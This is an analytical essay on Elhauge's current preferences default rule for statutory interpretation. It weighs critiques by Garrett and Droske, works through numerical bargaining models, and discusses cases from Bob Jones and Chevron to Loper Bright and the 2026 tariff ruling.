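The bill they would pass depends on who writes it and who can amend it. If the chamber that wants 60 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer 60 and the other will accept. If the other chamber makes the offer, the result is 80. If they bargain freely, they should end up between 60 and 80, because both would gain by moving any other bill into that range. But a powerful committee that wanted 40 might send both chambers a bill at 40 and prevent amendments. Both chambers would pass it because they prefer 40 to 25.

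Elhauge raised this problem in a companion article, where he criticised a model by Pablo Spiller and Emerson Tiller in which judges predict exactly what Congress will do. He pointed out that their model allowed any result between the two chambers' positions, and that they didn't explain how judges could tell which would occur. The same criticism applies to his own rule, although he never assumes judges can predict perfectly.

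Still, Elhauge's judge needs to know only which available reading would be closest to the bill that would pass, not the exact bill. The table assumes that the chambers bargain freely.

| What the two chambers want | Laws both prefer to 25 | Likely bargains | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | 25 to 95 | 60 to 80 | 65 |
| 40 and 80 | 25 to 55 | 40 to 55 | 45 |
| 50 and 70 | 25 to 75 | 50 to 70 | 45 or 65 |

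With chambers at 60 and 80, every likely bargain is closest to 65, so the judge can ignore the details of the negotiation. With chambers at 40 and 80, the answer is 45 (a law at exactly 55 would be a tie). With chambers at 50 and 70, the short list does not settle the matter, because a bargain at 52 would be closer to 45 and a bargain at 60 would be closer to 65. If a committee could force through a bill at 40, the answer in the top row would change from 65 to 45.

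The short list therefore removes much of the uncertainty about how far a new law would go, but it doesn't help when the question is whether any law could pass. *Chevron* had only two main readings, the whole factory or each smokestack, and Garrett doubted whether either had enough votes to pass.

What a legislature can enact also depends on the law it starts with. In the earlier example of overrides, chambers at 60 and 80 would replace a reading of 25 but not one of 65. If no court has yet interpreted the statute, it may be unclear which starting point to use.

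To avoid the problem of deadlock in the enacting legislature, Elhauge asks what it would have enacted if it had made a choice. Suppose a court thinks there was a 50 per cent chance of deadlock, a 20 per cent chance that the legislature would have enacted one reading, and a 15 per cent chance for each of two others. He leaves out the deadlock and doubles the other figures, which gives relative odds of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. That may be sensible for a legislature that did pass a statute on the subject. But he doesn't ignore deadlock in the current legislature, which may have passed nothing on it.

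### What happens under deadlock

When the current legislature is deadlocked, Elhauge would have courts follow the most recent preferences that had enough support to become law, which may not be the enacting legislature's. Suppose the 1970 legislature wanted 30, but in 1995 both chambers and the president amended a neighbouring clause of the statute in a way that clearly showed they wanted about 45. Today one chamber wants 20 and the other wants 80, so they can't agree on any change. Under Elhauge's rule, the court should choose 45, even though neither chamber wants that now.

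Official actions may also conflict. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to regulate cigarettes under a statute more than sixty years old. The agency's rule suggested that current officials wanted regulation, but several later statutes suggested that Congress didn't think the agency had this power. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency. According to Garrett, Elhauge defends the result on the ground that the evidence of current preferences was mixed, so the Court was right to rely on its best estimate of what the enacting legislature wanted.

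Garrett thinks that the country would probably have supported stricter tobacco regulation, but that the tobacco lobby could stop any bill in Congress. Elhauge's approach gives no weight to public support for a bill that a lobby can reliably block.

A judge may find it hard to tell whether a legislature is deadlocked or just busy with other things, since it passes no bill in either case. But the judge often doesn't need to know. If there has been no official action since 1970, Elhauge's rule tells the judge to follow the 1970 legislature's preferences, whether today's chambers are deadlocked or have never discussed the subject. If an amendment in 1995 revealed the legislature's preferences and there has been no action since, the judge follows the 1995 legislature in both cases.

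In practice, then, the judge spends less time imagining bills and more time looking for the last relevant law that passed. This answers much of Garrett's objection, because a law that passed had an actual text and supporters. But it also means that a judge applying the current preferences default rule may follow the preferences of a legislature that left office decades ago. Her objection still applies in full when the only official action is an agency rule, since Congress doesn't have to vote on such a rule.

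### Why choose the middle reading?

A court may consider all this evidence and still be unsure. As the first section explained, Elhauge would then have the court lean towards the middle reading, unless one of the outer readings is more likely than not to match the legislature's wishes. This can mean choosing the reading least likely to be right.

Suppose the three readings lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the court thinks the chances that the legislature wanted them are 40, 20 and 40 per cent. The expected distances from what the legislature wanted are:

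- Choosing 0 gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0.
- Choosing 1 gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.
- Choosing 2 gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0.

A judge who chooses 1 will be wrong 80 per cent of the time, but never by more than one step. A judge who chooses 0 or 2 will be right more often, but will be wrong by two steps 40 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the legislature's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, so a miss of two steps is twice as bad as a miss of one. If a two-step miss is instead *d* times as bad, the expected dissatisfaction is 0.2 + 0.4*d* for either end and still 0.8 for the middle. The middle is better only if *d* is greater than 1.5. If the legislature thinks every wrong reading is equally bad, *d* is 1, and the middle is the worst choice, with 0.8 against 0.6 for either end.

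That could happen if a statute required all railways to use the same track width but didn't make clear which of two existing widths it meant. A width halfway between them wouldn't fit any railway's trains. Elhauge's rule works better for matters of degree, such as how strict a safety standard should be.

He adds that courts with several judges tend towards the middle anyway, because they need a majority. In *Bakke* (1978), a case about race in university admissions, Justice Lewis Powell took a position between two groups of four justices. His opinion effectively became the law, although no other justice fully agreed with it.

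Garrett finds the proof persuasive, but she thinks it has "an air of unreality" because courts can't estimate such probabilities with much precision. She also doubts that Elhauge's meaning of "moderate" is clear. In his proof, the moderate reading is the one between the others, whether or not it is politically moderate. But a judge has to decide how to order the readings before finding the middle one.

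Suppose a pollution statute has three possible readings:

| Reading | Factories covered | Cut in pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factories only | 10 | 60% |
| Large and medium factories | 100 | 90% |
| All factories, but with weak limits | 500 | 20% |

If the judge ranks the readings by how much they cut pollution, the middle one covers only the largest factories. If the judge ranks them by how many factories they cover, the middle one covers large and medium factories. A judge who privately prefers either reading could therefore call it moderate. To choose the right ranking, the judge would need to know whether the legislature cared more about clean air or about the number of businesses it regulated. A judge who knew that might already have much less doubt about which reading to choose.

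## Does following later legislatures make laws harder to pass?

A default rule of following current preferences might do harm even if courts could estimate those preferences perfectly. People who expect courts to reinterpret a statute later may bargain differently before it passes. Interest groups may offer less for the law, and moderate legislators may refuse to vote for it.

### What a lasting law is worth

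In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, Landes and Posner (1975) treated legislation as something that interest groups buy from legislators with campaign money, votes and other support. A group provides this support at the start but receives the benefit year by year, often long after the legislators who passed the law have left office. If it expects a later legislature or an unsympathetic judge to take the benefit away, it will offer less. Legislative procedure gives some protection, because a law that is hard to pass is also hard to repeal. Independent judges give more, because a judge who doesn't need the present legislature's favour can enforce a deal that legislature dislikes.

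Suppose a law is worth 10 a year to dairy farmers and has a 5 per cent chance of being repealed each year. It will last 20 years on average, so the farmers can expect 200 in total, ignoring interest. If courts follow each new legislature's preferences, and this raises the yearly risk of losing the benefit to 20 per cent, the benefit will last only five years on average and be worth 50.

Elhauge replies that if a statute leaves a question open, the farmers' deal didn't include an answer to it, so a court that follows current preferences on that question takes away nothing they bargained for. Suppose 9 of the yearly 10 come from clear words and 1 from a favourable reading of an unclear clause. Only the 1 faces the higher risk, so the law is worth 9 × 20 + 1 × 5 = 185. Elhauge's rule gives the farmers a reason to get the clause written clearly, which would protect the other 15 of the full 200.

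Some evidence suggests that legislators respond to courts in this way. *Legislating for Litigation* argues that when Congress relies heavily on private lawsuits to enforce a statute, it settles more policy questions itself and writes the statute in more detail. The paper's explanation is that later politicians find courts hard to oversee and control.

But clear wording can lose a bill votes. Sponsors sometimes reach an understanding with moderates and record it only in a vague word, as happened with the National Environmental Policy Act. Elhauge's reply fails then, because the parties did make a deal on the point.

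One could also doubt that these deals deserve protection, since people who pay more for milk because of the farmers' law may be glad if it loses value. But this doubt doesn't help Elhauge much, because his argument depends on what the enacting legislature would choose, and a legislature that sells laws would want them to keep their value.

### The fifth vote

Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast applied a similar argument to legislators in *The Paradox of Expansionist Statutory Interpretations* (2007). The strongest supporters of a landmark law rarely have enough votes to pass it alone, so they accept limits to win over moderates. If courts later remove the limits, moderates have less reason to agree to the next compromise.

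Their model, as Droske describes it, has seven legislators arranged from left to right. The first four belong to the majority party and the other three to the minority. Each votes for a bill if it is closer than existing law to what he or she wants. Four votes make a majority, but it takes five to end a filibuster. The table adds invented figures on the earlier 0-to-100 scale of how strict regulation is.

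| Legislator | Wants | Distance from existing law (20) | Distance from the bill as written (55) | Distance from the bill as courts will read it (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 75 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 85 | 65 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 75 | 55 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 65 |

The first five legislators prefer the bill as written to existing law, so it passes. Now suppose they all expect courts to expand the law to 75, which is what the third legislator wants. The first four still prefer it to existing law. The fifth votes no, because 75 is 30 points from their preferred position and existing law is only 25 points away. The bill fails, and supporters who hoped courts would give them 75 get neither that nor the 55 in the bill.

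The vote also becomes more partisan. One member of the minority party had been willing to vote with the majority party, but now the legislature splits four to three on party lines, although nobody's opinions have changed.

In this example, the fifth legislator votes no only if the probability of expansion, *p*, is above 0.75. The expected distance from the new law is 10(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, or 10 + 20*p*, which must exceed 25. Sponsors can also allow for an expansion they can predict. If courts always add 20 points, a bill written at 45 will end up at 65, which is 20 points from what the fifth legislator wants, so it passes. The problem is worst when courts will move the law to 75 whatever the bill says, because then no change in wording can win the fifth legislator's vote.

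### Did court rulings drive moderates away?

Rodriguez and Weingast drew much of their evidence from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Ending the Senate filibuster against the bill required 67 votes, and 27 of the 71 senators who voted to end it were Republicans. Their leader, Everett Dirksen, had negotiated changes to the bill. Rodriguez and Weingast argued that courts later undid such compromises, as in *Weber*. They also cited *Calvert Cliffs*, an environmental case in which the court required new procedures that moderate legislators had bargained to avoid.

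They blamed the way judges used legislative history. A bill's keen supporters can easily exaggerate its reach in speeches, and a judge who relies on those speeches will miss the limits that won the moderates' votes. Supporters' concessions are better evidence, such as the memorandum by Senators Clark and Case, who wanted a strong law but admitted that it had a limit.

This history is evidence that courts sometimes went further than moderates had agreed to. It is much weaker evidence that moderates then withheld their votes for that reason, or that Congress polarised as a result.

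The timing of the court decisions is a problem for the theory. According to the abstract, reprinted in the trade-law blog post *Treaty-Making and Adjudication* (2006), Rodriguez and Weingast wanted to explain a shortage of progressive social legislation since the early 1970s. *Weber* was decided in 1979, too late to have started it. *Calvert Cliffs* was decided in 1971, but the next year Congress passed a major clean water law over President Nixon's veto, and in 1973 the House approved the Endangered Species Act by 355 votes to 4. Moderates may have needed time to learn what courts would do, but they had almost two decades before large majorities in both parties passed the Americans with Disabilities Act and a major revision of the Clean Air Act in 1990.

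The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is another awkward case for the theory. It overrode as many as twelve rulings that had cut back protection against discrimination at work, according to *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014). It also restored much of the approach of *Griggs*, an expansive reading that should have put moderates off if the theory is right. Droske had used the theory to doubt Elhauge's assurance that Congress would override civil rights rulings it strongly disliked. The 1991 Act shows that Congress could still do so twenty years after the supposed decline began.

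Polarisation also has other likely causes. Republicans replaced many conservative Democrats in the South, and the parties moved apart on taxes and budgets, where expansive readings of civil rights or environmental laws can't have mattered much. Causation may also run the other way. Duncan Hosie, quoted in Political Wire's *How the Supreme Court Broke Congress* (2026), argues that polarisation weakened Congress and emboldened the Supreme Court to dismantle laws, which made it still harder for Congress to legislate. He agrees with Rodriguez and Weingast that courts can obstruct lawmaking, but he blames them for undoing statutes rather than expanding them.

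Slocum (2008), in *The Problematic Nature of Contractionist Statutory Interpretations*, accepts their account of the 1960s and 1970s but points out that courts had since turned mostly to rules that narrow statutes. He thinks such rules may not deter moderates, although he considers them unfaithful to Congress. The model supports his view about moderates. If courts were expected to read the bill at 40, the fifth legislator would be only 5 points away, and the first four would still prefer the bill to existing law.

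Slocum doesn't pursue a problem that his observation raises for the theory. If expansive readings were a main cause of deadlock, the turn to narrow ones should have made compromise easier, yet Congress became more polarised. Partisan habits may persist after their cause has gone, but that possibility makes the theory much harder to test.

The model also assumes that legislators think about future courts when they vote. Neal Devins, in *Why Congress Does Not Challenge Judicial Supremacy* (2017), concludes that Congress rarely thinks about the courts when it passes laws. The congressional staff whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed did think about courts when they wrote committee reports. Both findings may be right, because staff write most of the records and members cast the votes, but the model works only if the members think ahead.

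When members do think ahead, they may become more willing to vote for a bill. Devins mentions Senator Arlen Specter, who in 2006 supported a bill that denied some military prisoners access to federal courts. Specter thought the provision unconstitutional, but said he was sure the courts would "clean it up". That was a constitutional question, and Devins regards such cases as unrepresentative. Still, a moderate who expects a court to move a law closer to his or her views has a reason to vote for it.

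A better test would compare fields of law, or states, where courts expanded statutes with those where they did not, and check whether moderates in the first group stopped crossing party lines. The risk the theory describes is real, but without such a comparison, the evidence that it polarised Congress is weak.

### Would Elhauge's rule lose the fifth vote?

Rodriguez would have judges follow the enacting legislature. *What is New in the New Statutory Interpretation?* (McCubbins and Rodriguez, 2005) describes rebuilding a statute to suit the current legislature as fundamentally different from interpreting it. Elhauge could agree, because his rule applies only where interpretation hasn't settled the meaning. But moderates may still worry about how courts will fill those gaps.

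Droske concedes that Elhauge's rule could avoid the deadlock, because it lets a reading change only when the legislature's preferences change. Courts couldn't move the law from 55 to 75 just because public opinion or the judges favoured 75. A later legislature would need five votes for 75, including its own fifth member's. The reading could also become more lenient if later legislators wanted that.

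However, requiring a reading to be enactable now protects the moderates of the later legislature, who may want something quite different from the moderates who passed the law. Suppose the fifth legislator wanted 45 in 1970, but the legislator now in that pivotal position wants 70. A reading of 75 may then be enactable, although the moderate who made the original deal would have voted against it. The words of the statute protect that moderate better. If they allow nothing above 65, the worst result is 20 points from 45, and the 1970 moderate should still vote for the bill.

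Judges decide what is ambiguous, and their politics may influence that decision. Droske cites a 1998 study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, which found that judges applied the *Chevron* doctrine selectively, in ways that suited their politics. Since *Chevron* called for deference only when a statute was ambiguous, Droske expects judges to treat Elhauge's rule the same way. If they can call almost any wording ambiguous, the moderate can't rely much on the limit of 65.

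The enactability requirement weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it. A judge who wrongly finds a statute ambiguous must still point to official action showing that enough officials would support the new reading. Dynamic theories that let judges rely on public values don't require such evidence. A default rule that follows the enacting legislature's preferences has the same problem, since a judge could call clear words ambiguous and then misdescribe what that legislature wanted.

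Droske's objection to relying on official action is stronger. Agencies answer mainly to the president and to the committees that oversee them. Their rules do not need the votes to end a filibuster, the stage at which moderates have the most influence. An agency might therefore adopt 75 when the fifth legislator would accept nothing above 70. A court that treats the agency's rule as reliable evidence would then follow it, even though 75 is not an enactable preference by Elhauge's own definition.

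Later statutes are better evidence because moderates had to vote on them, but a court can still go wrong by relying on a single clause. Suppose a new law contains one clause at 75 and another at 35. The fifth legislator may accept the package because the clause at 35 makes up for the clause at 75, which would fail in a separate vote. If a court uses only the clause at 75 to fill a gap in an older statute, it gives the law's strongest supporters, without any concession, a result they had to make a concession to get in the original bargain. The enactability requirement should rule this out, but a judge would have to reconstruct the bargain to know that the clause couldn't have passed alone. Droske suggests narrowing what counts as official action, and the case for doing so seems strongest for agency rules.

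Droske also argues that Elhauge undermines his own case by confining the rule to marginal questions. As with Garrett's point about rare signals, this limit reduces both what a legislature gives up and what it gains. Elhauge notes that even under an enactor preferences default rule, the old legislature's wishes prevail only until a later legislature cares enough to override them, and enactability does not change that.

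The objection also fits poorly with Droske's warning about deadlock. If the rule affects only a few marginal questions, most moderates have little reason to reject a whole bill because of it. The exception is when a vague clause won their votes, as in *Calvert Cliffs*. A moderate who cares enough about that clause might vote no even if a later change is unlikely. The enactability requirement wouldn't reassure such a moderate, because a later legislature may have the votes for exactly what the enacting legislature's moderates refused.

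## Do courts in fact follow the current legislature?

A moderate legislator has reason to fear later readings of a vague clause only if courts let later legislatures influence how they read it. Elhauge thinks American courts already do, and he offers the current preferences default rule partly as a description of their practice. He points to several doctrines that are hard to justify if a court cares only about the enacting legislature.

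### When Congress amends a statute and leaves a reading alone

When a court is free to reject an agency's or lower court's reading of an unclear clause, inaction by Congress adds very little support for that reading. But if Congress knew about the reading and left it in place while amending other parts of the statute, courts presume that it is right. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), when it held that the ordinary rules on drug approval applied to Laetrile, an unproven cancer treatment, even for dying patients.

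Lawyers call this the re-enactment doctrine, although an amendment to another part of the statute can also trigger it. According to Garrett, Elhauge would also count a new statute in the same area, as long as someone had brought the existing reading to Congress's attention.

Probability helps explain why an amendment that leaves a reading alone is stronger evidence of approval than silence. Suppose a court thinks Congress is equally likely to approve or disapprove of a reading. In ordinary times, a Congress that disapproves might have a 5 per cent chance of passing a correction, because the subject rarely reaches the agenda. If no correction comes, the chance that Congress approves rises only from 50 to about 51 per cent. If Congress is already amending the statute and its committees know about the reading, a Congress that disapproves might have a 60 per cent chance of adding a correction.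 If it adds none, the chance that it approves rises to about 71 per cent. These figures are invented, and in a real case members who want a correction may drop it to save the rest of the bill.

A court can sometimes apply the doctrine and still follow the enacting legislature. If Congress reenacts the disputed words, it becomes the enacting legislature for them, and the court can ask what it understood them to mean. This is not possible if Congress changes only the neighbouring clauses, because the disputed words still come from the earlier legislature and the amendment is evidence only of what the later one wants.

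### Tax exemptions for schools that discriminated

The federal tax code exempts organisations that operate exclusively for religious, charitable, educational and certain other purposes. Congress passed the first such exemption in 1894. Bob Jones University in South Carolina turned away unmarried Black applicants until 1975, and afterwards still banned dating and marriage between students of different races. But the university was clearly both religious and educational, and the text didn't exclude schools that discriminated.

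In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that it would stop granting tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. A federal court had already issued a preliminary injunction against such exemptions. The IRS reasoned that every tax-exempt organisation had to be "charitable" in the common-law sense, and that a school with a racially discriminatory policy wasn't.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the policy 8–1 in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had modelled the exemption on the law of charitable trusts, which requires a charity to benefit the public and not violate established public policy. A lower-court judge had pointed out that without such a requirement, even Fagin's school for pickpockets in *Oliver Twist* would count as educational.

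Burger then had to decide which period's public policy mattered. He conceded in a footnote that segregated schools would not have violated public policy in 1894, but held that "contemporary standards must be considered". He cited the Court's own rulings since 1954, the civil rights laws of the 1960s and orders by several presidents as evidence of those standards.

Burger also relied on what Congress had done since 1970. None of the thirteen bills to reverse the IRS policy had left committee, although Congress had amended the same section of the tax code many times. He admitted that failed bills are usually poor evidence. But in 1976 Congress had denied the exemption to social clubs with written policies of racial or religious discrimination, after a court ruled that segregated clubs could keep it. The committee reports on that law noted that racial discrimination was already inconsistent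 with an educational institution's exemption.

The record seems to weaken Garrett's suggestion that opponents of the policy could win in spending bills. The two congressmen who sponsored the limits on enforcement told the House that the limits would not affect the 1971 ruling that set out the policy. They were trying to stop stricter procedures that the IRS had proposed in 1978 and 1979.

Justice Lewis Powell's separate opinion is the best evidence in the case for Elhauge's view, because Powell relied on later official action rather than the reading he might have preferred for the original statute. He thought the dissent had a strong argument from the text, and he might well have agreed with its reading of the exemption if the Court had been writing before 1970. He voted with the majority because of "a decade of acceptance", and especially because of the 1976 law.

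Burger's opinion fits Elhauge's theory less closely. If the Congress of 1894 adopted a standard it expected to change with public policy, as Congress did with "restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act, then a judge who applies the policy of 1983 is still following the Congress of 1894. The 1976 law could also support the opposite result, since Congress excluded clubs that discriminated but not other groups that did. The answer to that objection is in the committee reports, not the text of the law.

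It is also unclear whether the ruling matched the enactable preferences of 1983. The Reagan administration had changed the government's position in 1982, so the Court had to appoint a private lawyer, William Coleman, to defend the IRS policy. Elhauge could reply that the 1976 law was still the latest sign of what both chambers and a president could agree on. If so, the Court followed a legislature from seven years earlier, as his rule requires when the current one is deadlocked.

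### Six tobacco laws and a change of mind

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the evidence from later statutes conflicted with a recent agency rule. The FDA had denied since its creation that it had authority over tobacco, but it changed its position in 1996. A 1938 law gave it power over products intended to affect the functions of the body, and the agency concluded that nicotine fit that description. It then restricted the sale and advertising of cigarettes to young people.

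The FDA lost by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the 1938 law required the FDA to remove products from the market if it couldn't find them safe. Since the agency had found tobacco extremely dangerous, it would have had to ban cigarettes. But since 1965 Congress had passed six laws on smoking and health, on matters such as warning labels and advertising, and these laws assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. Congress passed them while the FDA was saying it had no authority over tobacco, and O'Connor concluded that Congress had in effect ratified that view.

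Congress had also rejected bills that would have given the FDA this authority, but O'Connor expressly declined to rely on those rejections. She relied instead on what Congress had enacted, as the re-enactment doctrine requires.

The case still doesn't show that the Court was following anyone's current preferences. Congress had enacted the six tobacco laws, and courts must make statutes work together whatever today's legislators want. A judge who followed only the preferences of enacting legislatures could have joined O'Connor's opinion, reasoning that several later, more specific statutes limited an earlier general one.

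According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, Congress explicitly gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. The Court may still have judged the Congress of 2000 correctly, since by 2009 the country had elected a new president and new majorities in both chambers. The 2009 law also set up a separate system for tobacco and barred the agency from banning cigarettes altogether. In that respect, Congress agreed with O'Connor that the ordinary rules for drugs didn't suit tobacco.

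### *Chevron* as a current preferences rule

For forty years, *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 case, gave current officials more influence over old statutes than any other doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Chevron Deference* (2017) describes it as a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the court would have chosen another.

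The usual justification for deferring to agencies was that Congress, by leaving a gap, had implicitly given the agency power to fill it. Elhauge instead explains deference on the ground that the readings of politically accountable agencies are a good estimate of current enactable preferences. This would explain why an agency could change its reading after an election and still receive deference. A court that wanted only the best estimate of the enacting legislature's wishes would have had little reason to accept the change.

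Elhauge thinks he can also explain the exceptions. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), the Supreme Court limited *Chevron* mainly to readings that agencies adopted through fairly formal procedures, such as rulemaking with public comment. Elhauge regards interested groups' participation in these procedures as a sign that Congress and the president are paying closer attention. According to Garrett, Elhauge also thinks agencies should look for current preferences more freely than courts do, using informal evidence that a court would have to ignore.

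Garrett replies that an agency's reading reflects what a president can sustain, which may differ from what Congress would enact. Suppose again that the 1970 statute can be read as 25, 45 or 65, and that its current reading is 25. One chamber wants 25, while the other chamber and the president want 80. The first chamber would block any bill for a stricter rule. But the president's agency can announce a reading of 65, and the first chamber can't reverse it, because the other chamber and the president would block the bill. Under *Chevron*, a court would accept 65 even though Congress would never have enacted it.

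Elhauge can answer that agencies also depend on Congress for money. If the first chamber threatens the agency's budget, the agency may settle for 45. The agency's reading would then lie between what the president wants and what Congress would pass, but a court could not easily tell how close it was to either.

The Supreme Court also may not have relied much on *Chevron*. In 2008 William Eskridge and Lauren Baer published a study of 1,014 Supreme Court decisions from 1984 to 2006 that involved an agency's reading of a statute. The Court applied the *Chevron* test in only about 8 per cent of them, and in more than half it used no test of deference. Even in cases that seemed to qualify for *Chevron*, the Court ignored it about three-quarters of the time.

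Agencies still won roughly two-thirds of the cases in which the Court applied no deference test. The justices may have followed current officials without citing the doctrine, or they may have agreed with the agencies because the agencies had read the statutes correctly. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Lower courts took *Chevron* more seriously than the Supreme Court did. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker later examined more than 1,500 agency readings that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013, and found that the courts applied *Chevron* to about three-quarters of them. Elhauge's account therefore describes the appeals courts better than the Supreme Court, though he mostly discusses the Supreme Court's decisions.

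### What *Loper Bright* changed

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A fisheries agency had required owners of herring boats to pay up to about $710 a day for observers to monitor their catch. The fisheries law of 1976 didn't clearly allow or forbid this. Two appeals courts had upheld the rule by deferring to the agency.

Mulvey (2026), who was lead counsel for the fishing companies, writes in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* that under the ruling judges must now exercise their own judgement about a statute's meaning rather than defer to an agency. Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law.

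The decision removes much of the support for Elhauge's description of practice. Roberts repeated the fixed-meaning rule and also wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, however hard it may be to find. If so, courts never face a gap in which they could choose between two legislatures' preferences. Elhauge would reply that judges must still choose when the usual methods leave two readings equally plausible, whether or not they call one the best.

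*Loper Bright* also changed which agency readings courts treat as good evidence. Courts may still learn from an agency, and Roberts thought its views deserved particular respect if it had adopted them around the time of enactment and kept them since. Suppose an agency read the 1970 statute as 25 in 1971 and kept that reading for fifty years, but a new administration now prefers 65. Under *Chevron*, a court would have accepted 65 if it was reasonable. Now the court must decide for itself, and the 1971 reading carries more weight. An early reading is useful mainly as evidence of what the enacting legislature meant, so courts that draw on an agency's expertise now tend to favor that legislature over the current one.

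Current officials keep some influence because Congress can still expressly give an agency power to fill in a statute's details, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides how far the agency's power extends, and a new administration can change policy within that limit. But the agency gets this freedom from the enacting legislature's words, not from any general rule that favours current preferences.

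Roberts also left earlier rulings under *Chevron* in place. Some statutes will therefore keep a reading that an administration chose in, say, 1995 and a court accepted as reasonable. That reading may match neither what the enacting legislature wanted nor what the current one wants.

### Do major questions bring later Congresses back in?

In recent years the Supreme Court has also used a "major questions" doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress before using an old statute for a policy of great economic or political importance. The doctrine developed partly from *Brown & Williamson*, where O'Connor doubted that Congress would have delegated such an important decision so obscurely.

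In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the doctrine to a 1970 provision of the Clean Air Act that required the Environmental Protection Agency to base pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency had used the provision to justify a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Roberts wrote that Congress was unlikely to have given the agency that power in such vague words. He added that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined to enact" a similar programme itself. In 2009, for example, a bill to create a national market in emission permits passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate.

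A bill that failed in 2009 is very weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1970, but better evidence that Congress couldn't have enacted the agency's policy in 2009. To that extent, Roberts's argument resembles Elhauge's requirement that preferences be enactable. But Roberts used the failed bills to support a conclusion about the power the old statute gave the agency, and didn't propose that courts follow later Congresses in general.

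The next major test concerned tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president, in a declared emergency, to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose duties of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on most goods from China, because of drug trafficking. He also imposed duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners because of the trade deficit. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the government collected more than $200 billion from importers.

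The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, held by six votes to three that the Act didn't authorise tariffs. Roberts wrote for all six that a tariff is a tax, that the Act never mentions tariffs or duties, and that the government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts six further opinions besides his, and they show how divided the justices were on the major questions doctrine:

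- Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine and found no clear authorisation. Barrett sees it as common sense about how people give instructions, while Gorsuch sees it as a way to protect Congress's constitutional powers.
- Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. Jackson would also have relied on the committee reports behind the Act.
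- Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They thought the Act clearly covered tariffs, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway. Thomas added that the Constitution lets Congress give the president wide power over tariffs.

The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine looks weaker after this decision because only three justices used it to reach the result. But the dissenters still accepted it for domestic matters, so a majority may well apply it again.

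Roberts and Kavanaugh disagreed about what Congress had done in 1977, and their argument centred on the re-enactment doctrine. President Nixon had imposed a 10 per cent tariff on most imports in 1971. When importers sued, his administration defended it under an earlier statute that also let the president "regulate" importation, and in 1975 a specialised appeals court accepted that defence. Congress then copied those words into the 1977 Act. Kavanaugh argued that Congress must have understood them to include tariffs, and noted that a House committee report mentioned both Nixon's tariff and the court's ruling.

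Roberts replied that courts assume Congress has adopted an existing reading only if that reading was "well-settled", and a single limited ruling by an intermediate court didn't meet that standard. He also pointed out that the same House report had complained about presidents turning the earlier statute into something quite different from what Congress had intended. Kavanaugh conceded that the reading wasn't well settled, but thought what mattered was how Congress and the public would have understood the words in 1977. Both justices looked for the enacting legislature's meaning, and neither asked whether the current Congress supported the tariffs.

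The justices disagreed about what the current Congress could do. Roberts observed that if the Act allowed the tariffs, Congress could end them only with enough votes to overcome a veto. Gorsuch added that once a court reads a doubtful statute in the president's favour, Congress may find it almost impossible to take the power back. He compared the president to an agent who claims unusual authority. In 1841, for example, an English court held that the manager of a mine couldn't borrow on the owners' credit without express permission, even in an emergency.

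Kavanaugh answered that Congress had other ways to resist. It must approve most federal spending every year, so either chamber can refuse to fund a policy, and it can also use hearings and confirmation votes to pressure the president. Garrett and Elhauge disagree about agencies in much the same way. If Gorsuch is right, the survival of a president's policy is weak evidence of what Congress would enact. It is stronger evidence if Kavanaugh is right, although he acknowledged that Congress usually negotiates over many spending items at once.

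The major questions doctrine therefore protects the current legislature's power to decide but does not necessarily give it the result it wants. Even if the Congress of 2026 had strongly favoured the tariffs, the Court would have required it to pass a law. A judge applying Elhauge's rule might have upheld the tariffs if the Act was ambiguous and official action by Congress showed its support.

### Do judges' votes move with Congress?

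Judges may respond to the current legislature without admitting it in their opinions. Political scientists have looked for signs of this in private notes and voting records.

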